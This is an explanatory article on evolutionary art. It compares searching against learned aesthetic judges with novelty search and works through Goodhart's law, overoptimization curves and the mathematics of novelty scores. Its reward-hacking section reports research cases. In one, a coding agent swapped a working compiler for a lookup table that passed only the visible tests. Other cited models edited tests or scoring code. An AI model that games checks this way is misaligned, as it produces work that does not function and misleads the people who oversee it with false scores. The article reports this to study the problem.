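# Optimizing for learned aesthetic judges versus searching for novelty

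## Judges, goals and novelty in computer-generated art

Evolutionary art is computer-generated art in which a program makes many variants of an image, keeps a few, and makes new variants from those. In the earliest systems, a person chose which variants to keep. Since the 1990s, researchers have also used a *learned judge*, a model trained on examples or human ratings, whose score stands in for human judgement of quality. A learned judge can evaluate far more images than a person can, but the search often ends at high-scoring images that people do not value. Other researchers use no quality score and instead reward images that differ from those the search has already found.

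### How a program breeds images

An evolutionary algorithm handles each image in two forms: a genome, which is a set of instructions, and the picture that the computer draws from them. Suppose the genome is a formula that gives every pixel a brightness, and the horizontal coordinate X runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The genome `X` draws a ramp from dark on the left to light on the right. The genome `(abs X)`, the absolute value of X, draws a dark stripe down the middle that brightens towards both edges. A mutation is a small random change to the genome. If a mutation replaces the absolute value with a cosine, the genome becomes `(cos X)` and the picture is brightest in the middle. Selection acts on the pictures. The program copies the formulas behind the chosen ones, mutates the copies, draws the results and repeats the cycle.

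The swap from `(abs X)` to `(cos X)` comes from Karl Sims's *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (1991), which describes one of the first systems of this sort. Sims's program began with a grid of pictures made from simple random formulas. A person picked one or two from a population of 20 to 40, and the program filled the next grid with their mutated offspring. Some mutations wrapped a formula inside a new function or copied one part of it over another, so formulas could grow, and the search could reach patterns that no fixed set of adjustable settings would have allowed. Interesting images often took at least 10 to 40 generations, which could take only a few minutes on a parallel supercomputer. Users generally stopped trying to understand why a formula produced its image.

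Sims noticed that people used the system in two ways. Some had a picture in mind and kept choosing whatever came closer to it. Others had no target and followed whatever looked interesting. Later researchers developed separate algorithms for each approach.

### Why researchers trained a judge

The weakness of *interactive evolution*, in which a person chooses the parents, is that people get tired. Boschetti and Takagi, in *Visualization of EC Landscape to Accelerate EC Conversion*, put the practical limit at 10 to 20 candidates per generation and 10 to 20 generations per run. At the top of both ranges, a person sees 400 images. According to Sims, genetic algorithms that compute their scores by formula commonly keep 100 to 1,000 candidates or more, so a single automated generation can contain more candidates than a person sees in a whole session. Soderlund and Blair observe in *Adversarial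 Image Generation using Evolution and Deep Learning* that a pleasing image often takes several dozen generations, which is more than the practical limit for a person. These figures are roughly consistent, but they are practitioners' rules of thumb, not measurements of fatigue.

One remedy was to share the work among many users. Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016, let users publish the images they had bred and let others continue breeding from them. The site drew its images with compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), small networks that turn pixel coordinates into colours and so tend to draw regular patterns. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011), in *Picbreeder*, counted over 7,000 published images from over 140,000 generations of breeding. That is roughly 20 generations per published image, close to the usual limit for one person, but a line of descent could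 continue through many users.

The other remedy was to automate the person's choices. Sims had already suggested saving people's choices from many runs and building a system that could determine what makes an image succeed, although he called this "a difficult challenge". Three years later Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, trained neural networks on a user's preferences and used them to select images in the user's place.

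### Three sources of selection

A person, a hand-written formula and a learned judge can all do the job of selection, but they fail in different ways.

People who breed images for their own pleasure know best what they like, but they are slow, and their taste changes as they work. Pooling several people's choices is also difficult because their preferences conflict. Secretan and colleagues warn that systems that merge many users' input tend to produce mediocre results that satisfy nobody in particular, so Picbreeder let each user follow a separate branch.

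A hand-written formula is fast, avoids the fatigue of a human judge, and works well when the quantity of interest is easy to state. Sims's program, for example, estimated how long each image formula would take to draw and discarded the slow ones before the user saw them. Beauty is harder to define. Researchers have tried symmetry, contrast, complexity and other properties, but McCormack and Lomas (2020), in *Understanding Aesthetic Evaluation using Deep Learning*, judged that a universal measure was still out of reach. They point to psychological models in which a viewer's mood, past experience and surroundings all affect the response to an artwork. A formula that uses only the pixels can't account for these factors.

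A learned judge is as fast as a formula, and nobody has to put the criterion into words. Lomas, an artist who grows intricate cell-like forms by simulation, had scored 1,774 images from his own work on a scale of 0 to 10 over several weeks. McCormack and Lomas retrained an image-recognition network on 1,421 of the images and had it predict the scores of the other 353. Its root-mean-square error was about 0.7 points. That is a close match for such personal judgements, but the test images came from the same body of work as the training images, so the figure describes the network's accuracy only on familiar kinds of images. A search that maximizes the network's score isn't confined to those. McCormack and Lomas wanted the network to assist the artist, who would still make the final decisions.

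Some learned judges can be trained without ratings. Soderlund and Blair trained theirs to tell real images from images made by their program, then evolved new images until the judge classified them as real.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising a score without improving what people meant it to measure. Software offers a clearer example than art because checking whether a program works is easier than judging whether a picture is good.

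*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set 30 programming tasks for coding agents, AI systems that write, test and revise software with little human help. For each task, the agents could see one set of tests, while a second, hidden set combined the same features as ordinary use would. One task was to write a compiler for the programming language C, which translates C code into instructions a machine can run. An agent called Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that just looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

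Earlier in the same run, Codex had produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure wrapped around the agent followed its selection rule as written and replaced the compiler with the lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests. This is *goal-directed search*, which keeps and varies the candidates that score highest on a fixed measure of success.

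Reward hacking can be unintentional. On another of the tasks, a database, agents wrote separate pieces of code for separate features. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the pieces could not work together. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate, but they count it as reward hacking, and they found such failures to be much more common than outright exploits. Selection on a flawed score is enough to produce the same effect in evolved images, even though the mutations are random.

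Some reward hacks tamper with the scoring process itself. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes AI models that edited the tests or scoring code, often successfully, in METR's own trials on software and research tasks. The underlying weakness is general because, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), both engineered and learned scores only approximate what people want. Replacing an aesthetic formula with a learned judge therefore changes where the errors occur but does not remove them.

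### Searching without a quality target

Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley proposed in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), ignores quality and rewards a candidate only for differing from those found so far. The programmer chooses a *behaviour description*, the features by which the algorithm measures how far apart two candidates are. For a robot in a maze, this might be the place where the robot stops. The algorithm compares each new candidate with an *archive* of past ones, so a robot that stops in a familiar corner scores low. The method was meant to avoid *deception*, in which steps that raise a quality score lead away from the goal. For example, a robot rewarded for closeness to the exit may get stuck in a dead end beside it, because the true route first leads away. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley argue that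 a stated objective can in this way misdirect the search it is supposed to guide. However, *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) notes that novelty search gets lost when the space of possible behaviours has no limits. Later methods such as MAP-Elites restore a quality score but use it only to compare candidates of the same kind.

The wider ambition is *open-ended search*, which keeps producing new kinds of results without a final goal, as biological evolution, technology and art seem to do. According to O'Reilly's essay *Open-endedness*, most ordinary evolutionary algorithms run for a couple of days at most, and even those that aim at variety soon run out of new things to find. The example of open-ended search that researchers cite most readily is Picbreeder. The site set no objective, and *Questioning Representational Optimism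 in Deep Learning* (2025) credits this absence for the steady flow of new images. However, human taste still guided every step. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the site with AI models that can read images in place of users, again with no overall objective. When the researchers gave the models a larger number of different personalities, the collection became more varied, but nondescript, noisy and possibly adversarial images also spread through it. An adversarial image has details that happen to trigger a strong response in a model although a person sees nothing there. Earle and colleagues still regard credible open-endedness in an artificial system as an unsolved problem.

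Novelty search might still be open to reward hacking, although a narrow definition would rule this out because there is no quality score to inflate. It still scores candidates for novelty, using a behaviour description that somebody chose, and a candidate might score highly by being different in a way that nobody cares about. The noisy images in the Picbreeder experiment are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

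The choice between the two approaches may also affect oversight, meaning people's ability to check and correct what a system does. Zhao and colleagues observe that when coding agents write more than anyone can read, developers end up relying on the test score alone. A hacked score then falsely reassures them. But the researchers could expose the lookup table only because the task came with a specification from which they could write further tests. A search with no stated goal leaves an overseer with nothing comparable to test against. It is an open question whether this makes capable open-ended systems harder to oversee or only removes a misleading number.

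### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical theory is the most general evidence available, because a theorem holds wherever its assumptions do. Theory can show, for example, when *overoptimization* must occur, which is optimizing a judge's score past the point where real quality rises with it. But finding out whether a given image model meets a theorem's assumptions usually requires running the model.

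A controlled experiment changes one ingredient and keeps the rest fixed, so it can tie an effect to a cause. Its result applies mainly to the tasks and models that the researchers used. The experiment's measure can also be faulty. Zhao and colleagues caution that their hidden tests are finite, so a program that passes them all may still be wrong. The problem is worse in art, because the measure is often another learned model. Earle and colleagues, for example, measured the variety of their images by distances inside trained networks, which may miss the same things as the models that selected the images.

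Case reports show that something can happen. For example, a single lookup-table compiler refutes the idea that a high test score guarantees a working program. But case reports don't reliably show how often such things happen, because people write up the surprising runs and forget the dull ones. Deliberate exploits were rare in the SpecBench results, where the researchers also categorized the less striking failures.

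For systems that don't exist yet, much of the case rests on conceptual argument. Such argument is useful for identifying hidden premises, such as the assumption that a search without a goal is also a search without preferences, and for working out which conclusions depend on them. But it can't establish how large an effect would be. A system that keeps producing unforeseen things may well be harder to predict, but how much harder, and whether closer inspection could make up the difference, are empirical questions.

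## Theory: why optimizing a learned judge finds its errors

A learned judge's score S can be written as S = Q + E, where Q is the candidate's true quality and E is the judge's error. A search that selects on S alone cannot distinguish an excellent candidate from an overrated one, so it keeps both. The selected candidates therefore tend to have higher E than the full set of candidates, even if E averages zero across that set.

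The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a related problem in monetary policy in 1975. Later writers generalized his remark into Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a reliable guide to what it measured once people aim at it. The law had no precise mathematical form until recently, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025). Recent work shows that the damage from aiming at a measure depends on how its errors are distributed and how they relate to quality.

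### How much of a winning score is error

The simplest search is best-of-n selection, which generates n independent candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose quality and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the score has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 10,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.85, so the best of 10,000 candidates scores about 3.85 × 1.41 ≈ 5.4 on average. Quality and error have the same distribution, so each contributes about 2.7 of that score. A perfect judge would have picked a candidate with a quality of about 3.85 on average.

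Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal distributions. When both means are zero, a candidate with score s has an expected quality of

E[Q | S = s] = s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)).

On average, quality and error thus contribute to the winning score in proportion to their variances. If the error had three times the standard deviation of quality, the highest score among 10,000 candidates would be about 12.2, of which only 1.2 would come from quality.

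Adding candidates improves the winner's quality, but slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites the classical bound that the largest of N standard normal draws averages at most √(2 log N), where log is the natural logarithm. In the equal-variance example, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the winner's quality from about 1.8 to about 2.7. The error in the winner's score grows by the same amount, so the score increasingly overstates quality. This is not yet overoptimization, because quality is still rising.

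### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If quality stays standard normal but the error follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the errors have the same spread as before, but a few are very large. The highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates now scores about 17.5 on average, of which only about 0.3 is quality. Picking the higher-scoring of just two candidates would give an average quality of about 0.44. The larger search does worse because it usually picks the candidate whose quality the judge overestimates most.

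Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of quality and heavy-tailed, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected quality of the candidates that pass falls back to the average of all candidates as the required score rises. If the error is independent but its tail is light enough, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead grows without bound.

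As a safeguard, people who train a generator against a judge often penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of outputs has moved from the original. It is the average, over the new outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. Kwa and colleagues' main result is that when scores are heavy-tailed, a generator can raise its average score without limit with almost no KL divergence.

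A generator can raise its average score with little KL divergence by producing extremely high scores very rarely. In the t-distribution example, if a generator moves 1% of its outputs to scores above 1,000, this adds at least 10 to the average score and increases the KL divergence by about 0.17 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Moving only 0.01% of outputs to scores above 100,000 also adds at least 10 to the average, but increases the KL divergence by only about 0.003 nats. The quality of the outputs barely changes in either case.

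The proof shows only that such generators exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open judges of text and found little sign of them. One judge's scores on 16,000 passages written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed. A direct search for high-scoring text found no enormous scores either. Using the best text it found for 1% of outputs would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the two judges' errors are light-tailed, but they don't show whether the same is true of image judges.

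*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) later replaced the KL divergence penalty with Rényi divergence. Order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the average increase in likelihood, whereas KL divergence is the average of the logarithms. A rare but huge increase therefore dominates the order-2 measure. The two shifts above have KL divergences of 0.17 and 0.003 nats, but order-2 Rényi divergences of about 13 and 18. Zhang and colleagues proved that capping the Rényi divergence limits the possible gain in score for a wide class of heavy tails, although the class excludes power laws such as the t-distribution.

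They also trained a small language model on a judge's scores, which they had raised to high powers to make the tails artificially heavy. Quality, as estimated by a stronger model, rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but mostly rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. The theorem caps only the judge's score, so it doesn't guarantee good outputs.

### Errors that depend on quality

Even when a judge's errors are light-tailed, selecting for high scores can fail if the judge is less reliable for some candidates than for others. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal. The judge scores candidates correctly if their quality is below −1 or above 1, but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of the middling candidates. Very high scores then come almost entirely from overrated middling candidates. However strict the selection becomes,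 the expected quality of the winners ends up no higher than 1.

A similar effect can make quality rise at first and fall later. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n selection succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If right answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have more variable scores, a small n favours right answers and a large n favours wrong ones. For normal distributions, the crossover comes at roughly

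n* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)],

where μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation. Suppose that the means differ by 1 and right answers have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000 samples. At 1.5, it comes at about 7. Small differences in the judge's reliability can therefore decide whether a large search helps.

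A correlation between quality and error is not always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi considered normally distributed quality and error with variances a and b and covariance c. Among candidates that score above a high threshold m, expected quality is about m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). If quality varies more than error, the fraction is positive and expected quality keeps rising with m. Otherwise, a strong enough negative correlation makes a + c negative, and expected quality falls as m rises.

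Majka and El-Mhamdi also constructed a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors tend to fall on the worst candidates. In this case, optimizing the score drives quality to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had already distinguished a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

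### Errors outside the training data

The errors discussed so far behave like random noise, but a learned judge can also fail systematically on candidates unlike its training data. In the taxonomy that Gao and colleagues use, selecting for noise is "regressional" Goodhart and failure outside the training data is "extremal" Goodhart. They give the example of a judge trained on text in which longer answers are better. The judge may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and a search will then produce answers far longer than anybody wants.

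The usual accuracy figures, such as McCormack and Lomas's for their network, measure errors only on ordinary candidates. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes image judges trained on human preferences as accurate only within their training distribution. Optimization can push a generator outside that distribution, towards features such as visual noise or extreme colour saturation that raise the score but make the picture worse.

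In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) evolved images that people could not recognize but image classifiers labelled with near-certainty, and proposed an explanation for these errors. A classifier learns p(y|X), the probability of a label y given an image X, by dividing the whole space of possible images into regions, one for each label. Most of that space contains no real images, but every point in it still gets a label. Deep inside a region, far from any boundary, the classifier can be extremely confident even if no training image lies nearby.

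As a one-dimensional example, suppose two equally common groups of numbers follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred on −1 and +1. The correct probability that a number x belongs to the positive group is 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)). This is 88% at x = 1, the middle of that group, and more than 99.9999% at x = 10, although members of the group are about 400 quadrillion times rarer there than at 1. A classifier that gives these probabilities is correct, because a number at 10 that came from one of the groups would almost certainly be from the positive one. But its confidence doesn't measure how likely such a number is to occur. Similarly, a judge that predicts ratings from images doesn't measure how likely those images are to occur.

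Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a generative model could fill this gap because it also learns p(X), the probability of the image itself. A system could then discount confident answers about very improbable images. In 2015, generative models did not scale well enough to large collections of photographs to test this idea.

Later work showed that a low p(X) is not a reliable sign that an image is unfamiliar. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained generative models on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher probability to photographs of house numbers, which they had never seen, than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. The experiment did not test images evolved to fool a classifier, so a low p(X) might still identify some of those.

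He and colleagues instead treat it as a warning sign when the judge being optimized for ranks an image far higher than two other judges do. This check can expose mistakes peculiar to that judge, but not mistakes that all three share. They could plausibly share mistakes if they learned from similar images.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues made the standard early measurements of how quality changes as optimization continues. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" judge of text instead. They trained smaller judges on its preferences, optimized language-model outputs against one of them, and scored the results with the gold judge. Gold scores first rose and then fell, while the smaller judge's scores kept rising.

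They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which has an exact formula for best-of-n selection. Give every possible output a rank u between 0 for the lowest score and 1 for the highest. Ordinary sampling spreads u evenly over this range. The winner of n samples has density n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 must all rank below it. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the winners gives

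KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 10,000, this is 9.21 − 1.00 = 8.21 nats. The winner is typically about 3,700 times as likely under selection as under ordinary sampling. The formula depends only on n, so selection shifts the outputs equally far whether the judge is good or terrible.

With d = √KL, Gao and colleagues found that gold scores R, measured from a starting value of zero, followed

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection;
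- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, which changes the generator itself through repeated training.

The constants α and β depend on the judge. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls below its starting point once d exceeds α/β. At n = 10,000, d is about 2.87, so the curve is already past its peak for any judge with α/(2β) below 2.87. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

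They attributed the shortfall in α to noise and most of β to the judge's failures outside its training data. Larger judges had a smaller β. Independent normal noise can't explain the fall in quality, because with such noise quality always rises with the score. Kwa and colleagues had found that scores were light-tailed, and they suspected that the errors depend on quality.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula for these curves also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate judge. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, saw a similar divergence when they trained an image generator only on the score of CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches its caption. After 400 steps, the CLIP score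 had risen by 7.3%, while the scores of two models of human preference had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. In their model, the true quality of each possible response is an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ, and the judge learns from M comparisons between pairs of responses. The gain in quality over ordinary sampling is then at most

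σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget and p is the fraction of responses that suit a given prompt. The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. In the model, the comparisons reveal nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those yields average quality.

At n = 10,000, the KL term allows a gain of about 4.05σ, slightly above the 3.85σ that a perfect judge achieves. If one response in a hundred suits each prompt, the data term caps the gain at about 2.3σ with 600 comparisons, regardless of further searching. With 300,000 comparisons, the cap rises to about 4.2σ, and the KL term becomes the limit.

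The model is simplified, since real judges generalize to similar responses, but its prediction fits experiments well. Aouad and colleagues trained text judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger judge and tried best-of-n selection up to n = 8,192. For the smallest judge with noise-free labels, a curve proportional to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape remains uncertain for that judge. Curves proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. Collecting ten times as much data therefore only modestly increases how far a judge can safely guide a search.

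### When optimizing a judge is harmless

If candidates with higher scores are better on average across the whole range the generator can produce, the expected quality of the best-of-n winner cannot fall as n increases, because a larger n only moves the winner to higher scores. Independent normal quality and error satisfy this condition, and so do correlated normal quality and error if quality varies more than error. Independence alone is not enough, as the t-distribution example shows, and neither are light tails alone.

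A bounded score, such as a rating from 0 to 10, prevents the runaway averages that Kwa and colleagues describe, but a worthless image can still score 10.

High scores must go with high quality among the images the search reaches, and this condition is harder to meet when the search changes the generator. Best-of-n selection draws every candidate from the same source, so people can check a sample of its high scorers. Evolution and reinforcement learning build on earlier winners and can reach images that the original generator would almost never have made. A test set of ordinary images provides little evidence about whether high scores still go with high quality among those images.

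When the condition fails, limited optimization can still be useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves an extreme version of this for capable agents that pursue a fixed objective in a complex environment. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent that fully optimizes an imperfect objective does worse than one that acts at random, while an agent with suitably limited capabilities produces valuable results. One assumption is that almost all possible outcomes are far worse than the present situation. A search for images usually risks nothing worse than a bad picture, but it too may do best if it stops early.

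## Theory: what novelty search rewards and what can still exploit it

Novelty search without a learned judge cannot exploit a judge's errors, but its novelty score can still reward differences that nobody cares about. How easily this happens depends mainly on the behaviour description.

### How the algorithm works

Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, give a simple version of the algorithm. It starts with a random population and an empty archive, and then repeats five steps:

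1. Mutate members of the population to produce offspring.
2. Run every parent and offspring, and describe its behaviour as a list of numbers. These could be a maze robot's final coordinates, or an image's average brightness and contrast.
3. Find each candidate's k nearest neighbours among the parents, the offspring and the archive, and average its distances to them. This average is the candidate's novelty score.
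4. Add some of the offspring to the archive.
5. Keep the candidates with the highest novelty scores as the next population.

If b(x) is the behaviour description of candidate x, and x₁, …, x_k are its k nearest neighbours, the novelty score is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(b(x), b(x₁)) + … + dist(b(x), b(x_k))].

The distance is usually the straight-line distance. A candidate's score can change from one generation to the next because the archive and the population change. Researchers still use essentially the same formula, for example in *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026).

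Most studies set k to 15. In *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015) tried six values from 1 to 199 in simulated mazes, and no other value had a significantly higher success rate than 15. The method of choosing candidates for the archive mattered more. Lehman and Stanley archive every candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold, but Gomes and colleagues found that archiving a few offspring at random made the search explore more evenly than archiving the most novel ones.

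Lehman and Stanley expect quality to emerge as a by-product of novelty, and give the example of a two-legged robot that at first only falls over. Novelty search rewards it for falling in new ways. Once it has tried the few simple ways to fall, it can do something new only by staying upright for longer. The argument depends on physics limiting the number of ways to fall.

### Why repeating an exploit stops paying

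Suppose that k = 1, each behaviour description has two numbers, and the archive holds the points (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). A candidate at (1,1) scores 1, its distance from the nearest archived point. A candidate at (5,5) scores √(4² + 5²) ≈ 6.4. If the second candidate is a robot that reached (5,5) through a bug in the simulator, novelty search still gives it the higher score.

But once (5,5) is in the archive, an exact copy scores 0 and a near copy at (5.1, 5) scores only 0.1. The candidate at (1,1) now beats both, so repeating the exploit does not work. Under a fixed measure of success, by contrast, the lookup-table "compiler" in SpecBench would earn the same high score however often an agent submitted it.

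With a larger k, the reward fades more slowly. At k = 3, the first copy of (5,5) still scores about 4.3, compared with 1.1 for the candidate at (1,1). A copy scores 0 only when the archive and the population together already hold three others at the same point, or fifteen at the usual k = 15.

The archive also does not stop an exploit that can keep changing. Once (5,5) is in the archive, a candidate at (10,10) scores about 7.1, and once that is added, (15,15) scores about 7.1 again. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from a maze, robots could score as novel by wandering off in slightly different directions, and the search rarely solved the maze.

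Limiting the space lowers the scores but doesn't stop the search. If 10,000 archived points form an even grid in a square with sides of length 1, no new point inside the square can be more than about 0.007 from its nearest neighbour. But selection only compares candidates with one another, so the most novel one still reproduces, however low its score. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that a search can keep producing robots that stop in slightly different places long after the differences are of any interest.

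### Noise that stays novel

The problem is worse when the behaviour description contains many numbers. Suppose that a program describes a small greyscale image by its 784 pixels (28 rows of 28), each with a brightness between 0 and 1. A sheet of random noise gives every pixel an independent, uniformly random brightness. The squared difference between two such pixels averages 1/6, so the distance between two sheets is about

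√(784 × 1/6) ≈ 11.4.

The distance varies little from pair to pair because it combines 784 independent differences. Even if the archive held a million sheets of noise, a new sheet would typically be a little more than 10 away from the nearest one. Noise therefore stays novel for as long as any search could run. Averaging over more neighbours makes little difference, since they are all about equally far away.

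Meaningful changes can easily score lower. If a new shape covers a quarter of an archived picture and changes the brightness there by 0.5, the new picture is only √(196 × 0.25) = 7 from the old one. Noise made only of black and white pixels scores higher still, because two such pictures are about 19.8 apart. A search that maximizes this kind of novelty may therefore favor harsh noise over a new drawing.

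In *Desperately Searching for Something*, Bowman and Grindrod (2022) found a related effect in spaces with far fewer dimensions. They grew archives by mutating stored points and accepting each mutant that was more than a fixed distance from every stored point. With more dimensions, the program accepted a larger share of the mutants, but the archive filled less of the space. Small balls drawn around the archived points filled about 43% of the test region in two dimensions but only 0.5% in six, where the densest regular arrangement would fill about 37%. A steady supply of novel candidates is therefore poor evidence that a search is covering its space.

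Researchers who study curiosity-driven learning call a similar failure the "noisy TV" problem. Their agents typically earn a reward for observations they fail to predict, which encourages them to visit unfamiliar places. If one room contains a television showing random static, an agent may stay there and watch, because the next frame never becomes predictable. Novelty search rewards distance from stored behaviours instead of prediction error, but static can exploit it too, because neither reward distinguishes endless random variation from variation worth exploring.

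Whether an image search reaches noise also depends on how the program draws its images. A small CPPN, for example, can't easily produce noise. Lehman and Stanley similarly argue that when robot controllers start as small neural networks and gradually grow, simple behaviours come first, and chaotic ones usually require larger networks. In their maze experiments, describing each robot by 400 numbers instead of 2 did not significantly slow the search. This is good evidence that novelty search can work with a long description, but the walls and the robot's limited speed ruled out most conceivable paths. Nothing comparable restricts a program that can set every pixel independently.

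A shorter description of each image can remove the incentive to produce noise. Two images of random noise typically differ in average brightness by only about 0.01 and have nearly the same contrast. If the description contains only average brightness and contrast, every noise image after the first adds almost no novelty. However, a portrait and a landscape with the same brightness and contrast also count as the same image.

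A short description can also create a new exploit. Doncieux and colleagues give the example of a maze robot described only by the direction it faces at the end of a run. The robot can reach every possible behaviour by spinning on the spot, without exploring the maze. The novelty scores would be correct, but the search would produce nothing useful for navigation. This fits the definition of reward hacking, even though the search has no quality score.

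### Does novelty search sample behaviours evenly?

A program can only change behaviours indirectly, by changing genomes. Many different genomes may lead to the same behaviour, so random mutation usually visits some behaviours far more often than others. In *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective*, Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue that novelty search corrects this imbalance and, in the long run, behaves like uniform random search in the space of behaviours, where regions of equal size receive equal shares of the candidates. They support this with a model that they checked against a standard novelty search experiment.

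A one-dimensional example shows why this is plausible. Suppose behaviours lie between 0 and 1, k = 1, and the archive holds 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. A candidate at 0.6, in the middle of the widest gap, scores 0.4, while one at 0.15 scores 0.05. After 0.6 enters the archive, the best remaining positions are 0.4 and 0.8, which both score 0.2. The middle of the widest gap always has the highest score, so the archive gradually evens out.

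For this to work, the set of reachable behaviours must be bounded, because no uniform distribution exists over an infinite space. Mutation must also be able to move candidates into the gaps. According to *Selection-Expansion* (Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues, 2021), novelty search assumes that a small change to a candidate in a sparse region will produce another candidate in that region. This assumption often fails for robots controlled by neural networks, where a small change to the network can change the behaviour greatly. Chenu and colleagues found that the search's success then depends strongly on the rules for which candidates to keep.

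The archive also has to be large enough. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) studies a toy problem in which all possible behaviours lie along a flat spiral with 15 turns. Straight-line distance is misleading here because points on neighbouring turns are close together but far apart along the curve. In one version, mutations also tended to push candidates outwards. Without an archive, the search covered the whole spiral only with distance measured along the curve and unbiased mutations.

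An unlimited archive overcame both difficulties. As the outer turns filled up, the population moved back towards the centre, then kept swinging out and back, less widely each time. Archives limited to 50, 100 or 200 candidates failed because they were too small to push the population all the way back. Consistent success required an archive of more than 1,000 candidates, although the population had only 30 members. In this problem the archive helped by sending the search back to old places, although researchers often say that it prevents such returns.

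The claim is also about the long run and gives no guarantee for a run of ordinary length. Gomes and colleagues divided the reachable part of each maze into 100 equal regions and measured how evenly novelty search filled them. The archive type and the value of k both affected the evenness, and no setting came close to a perfectly even spread.

Some critics dispute this description. Bowman and Grindrod argue that a method with a memory should do better than uniform random search, since it can avoid places it has already sampled. However, they treat the original claim as one about the space of parameters, when it is about behaviours. Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, objects to the idea that novelty search has no objective. In Wiegand's view, the objective is a good archive, one whose points cover the space and are well apart.

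Wiegand tested a simplified version of novelty search in an unbounded five-dimensional space. The archive soon stopped reaching new parts of the space, although the program kept adding points. The test measured distances between genomes instead of behaviours. It also used the largest distance between any two points to estimate how well they were spaced, but that distance reflects the archive's width more than its spacing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about novelty search in practice, but the argument about a hidden objective does not depend on it.

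Even uniform sampling would not be neutral, because "uniform" depends on how the program describes images. If it describes them by average brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, uniform sampling gives half of them a brightness below 0.5. If it uses the square of the brightness, which contains the same information, only a quarter have a brightness below 0.5.

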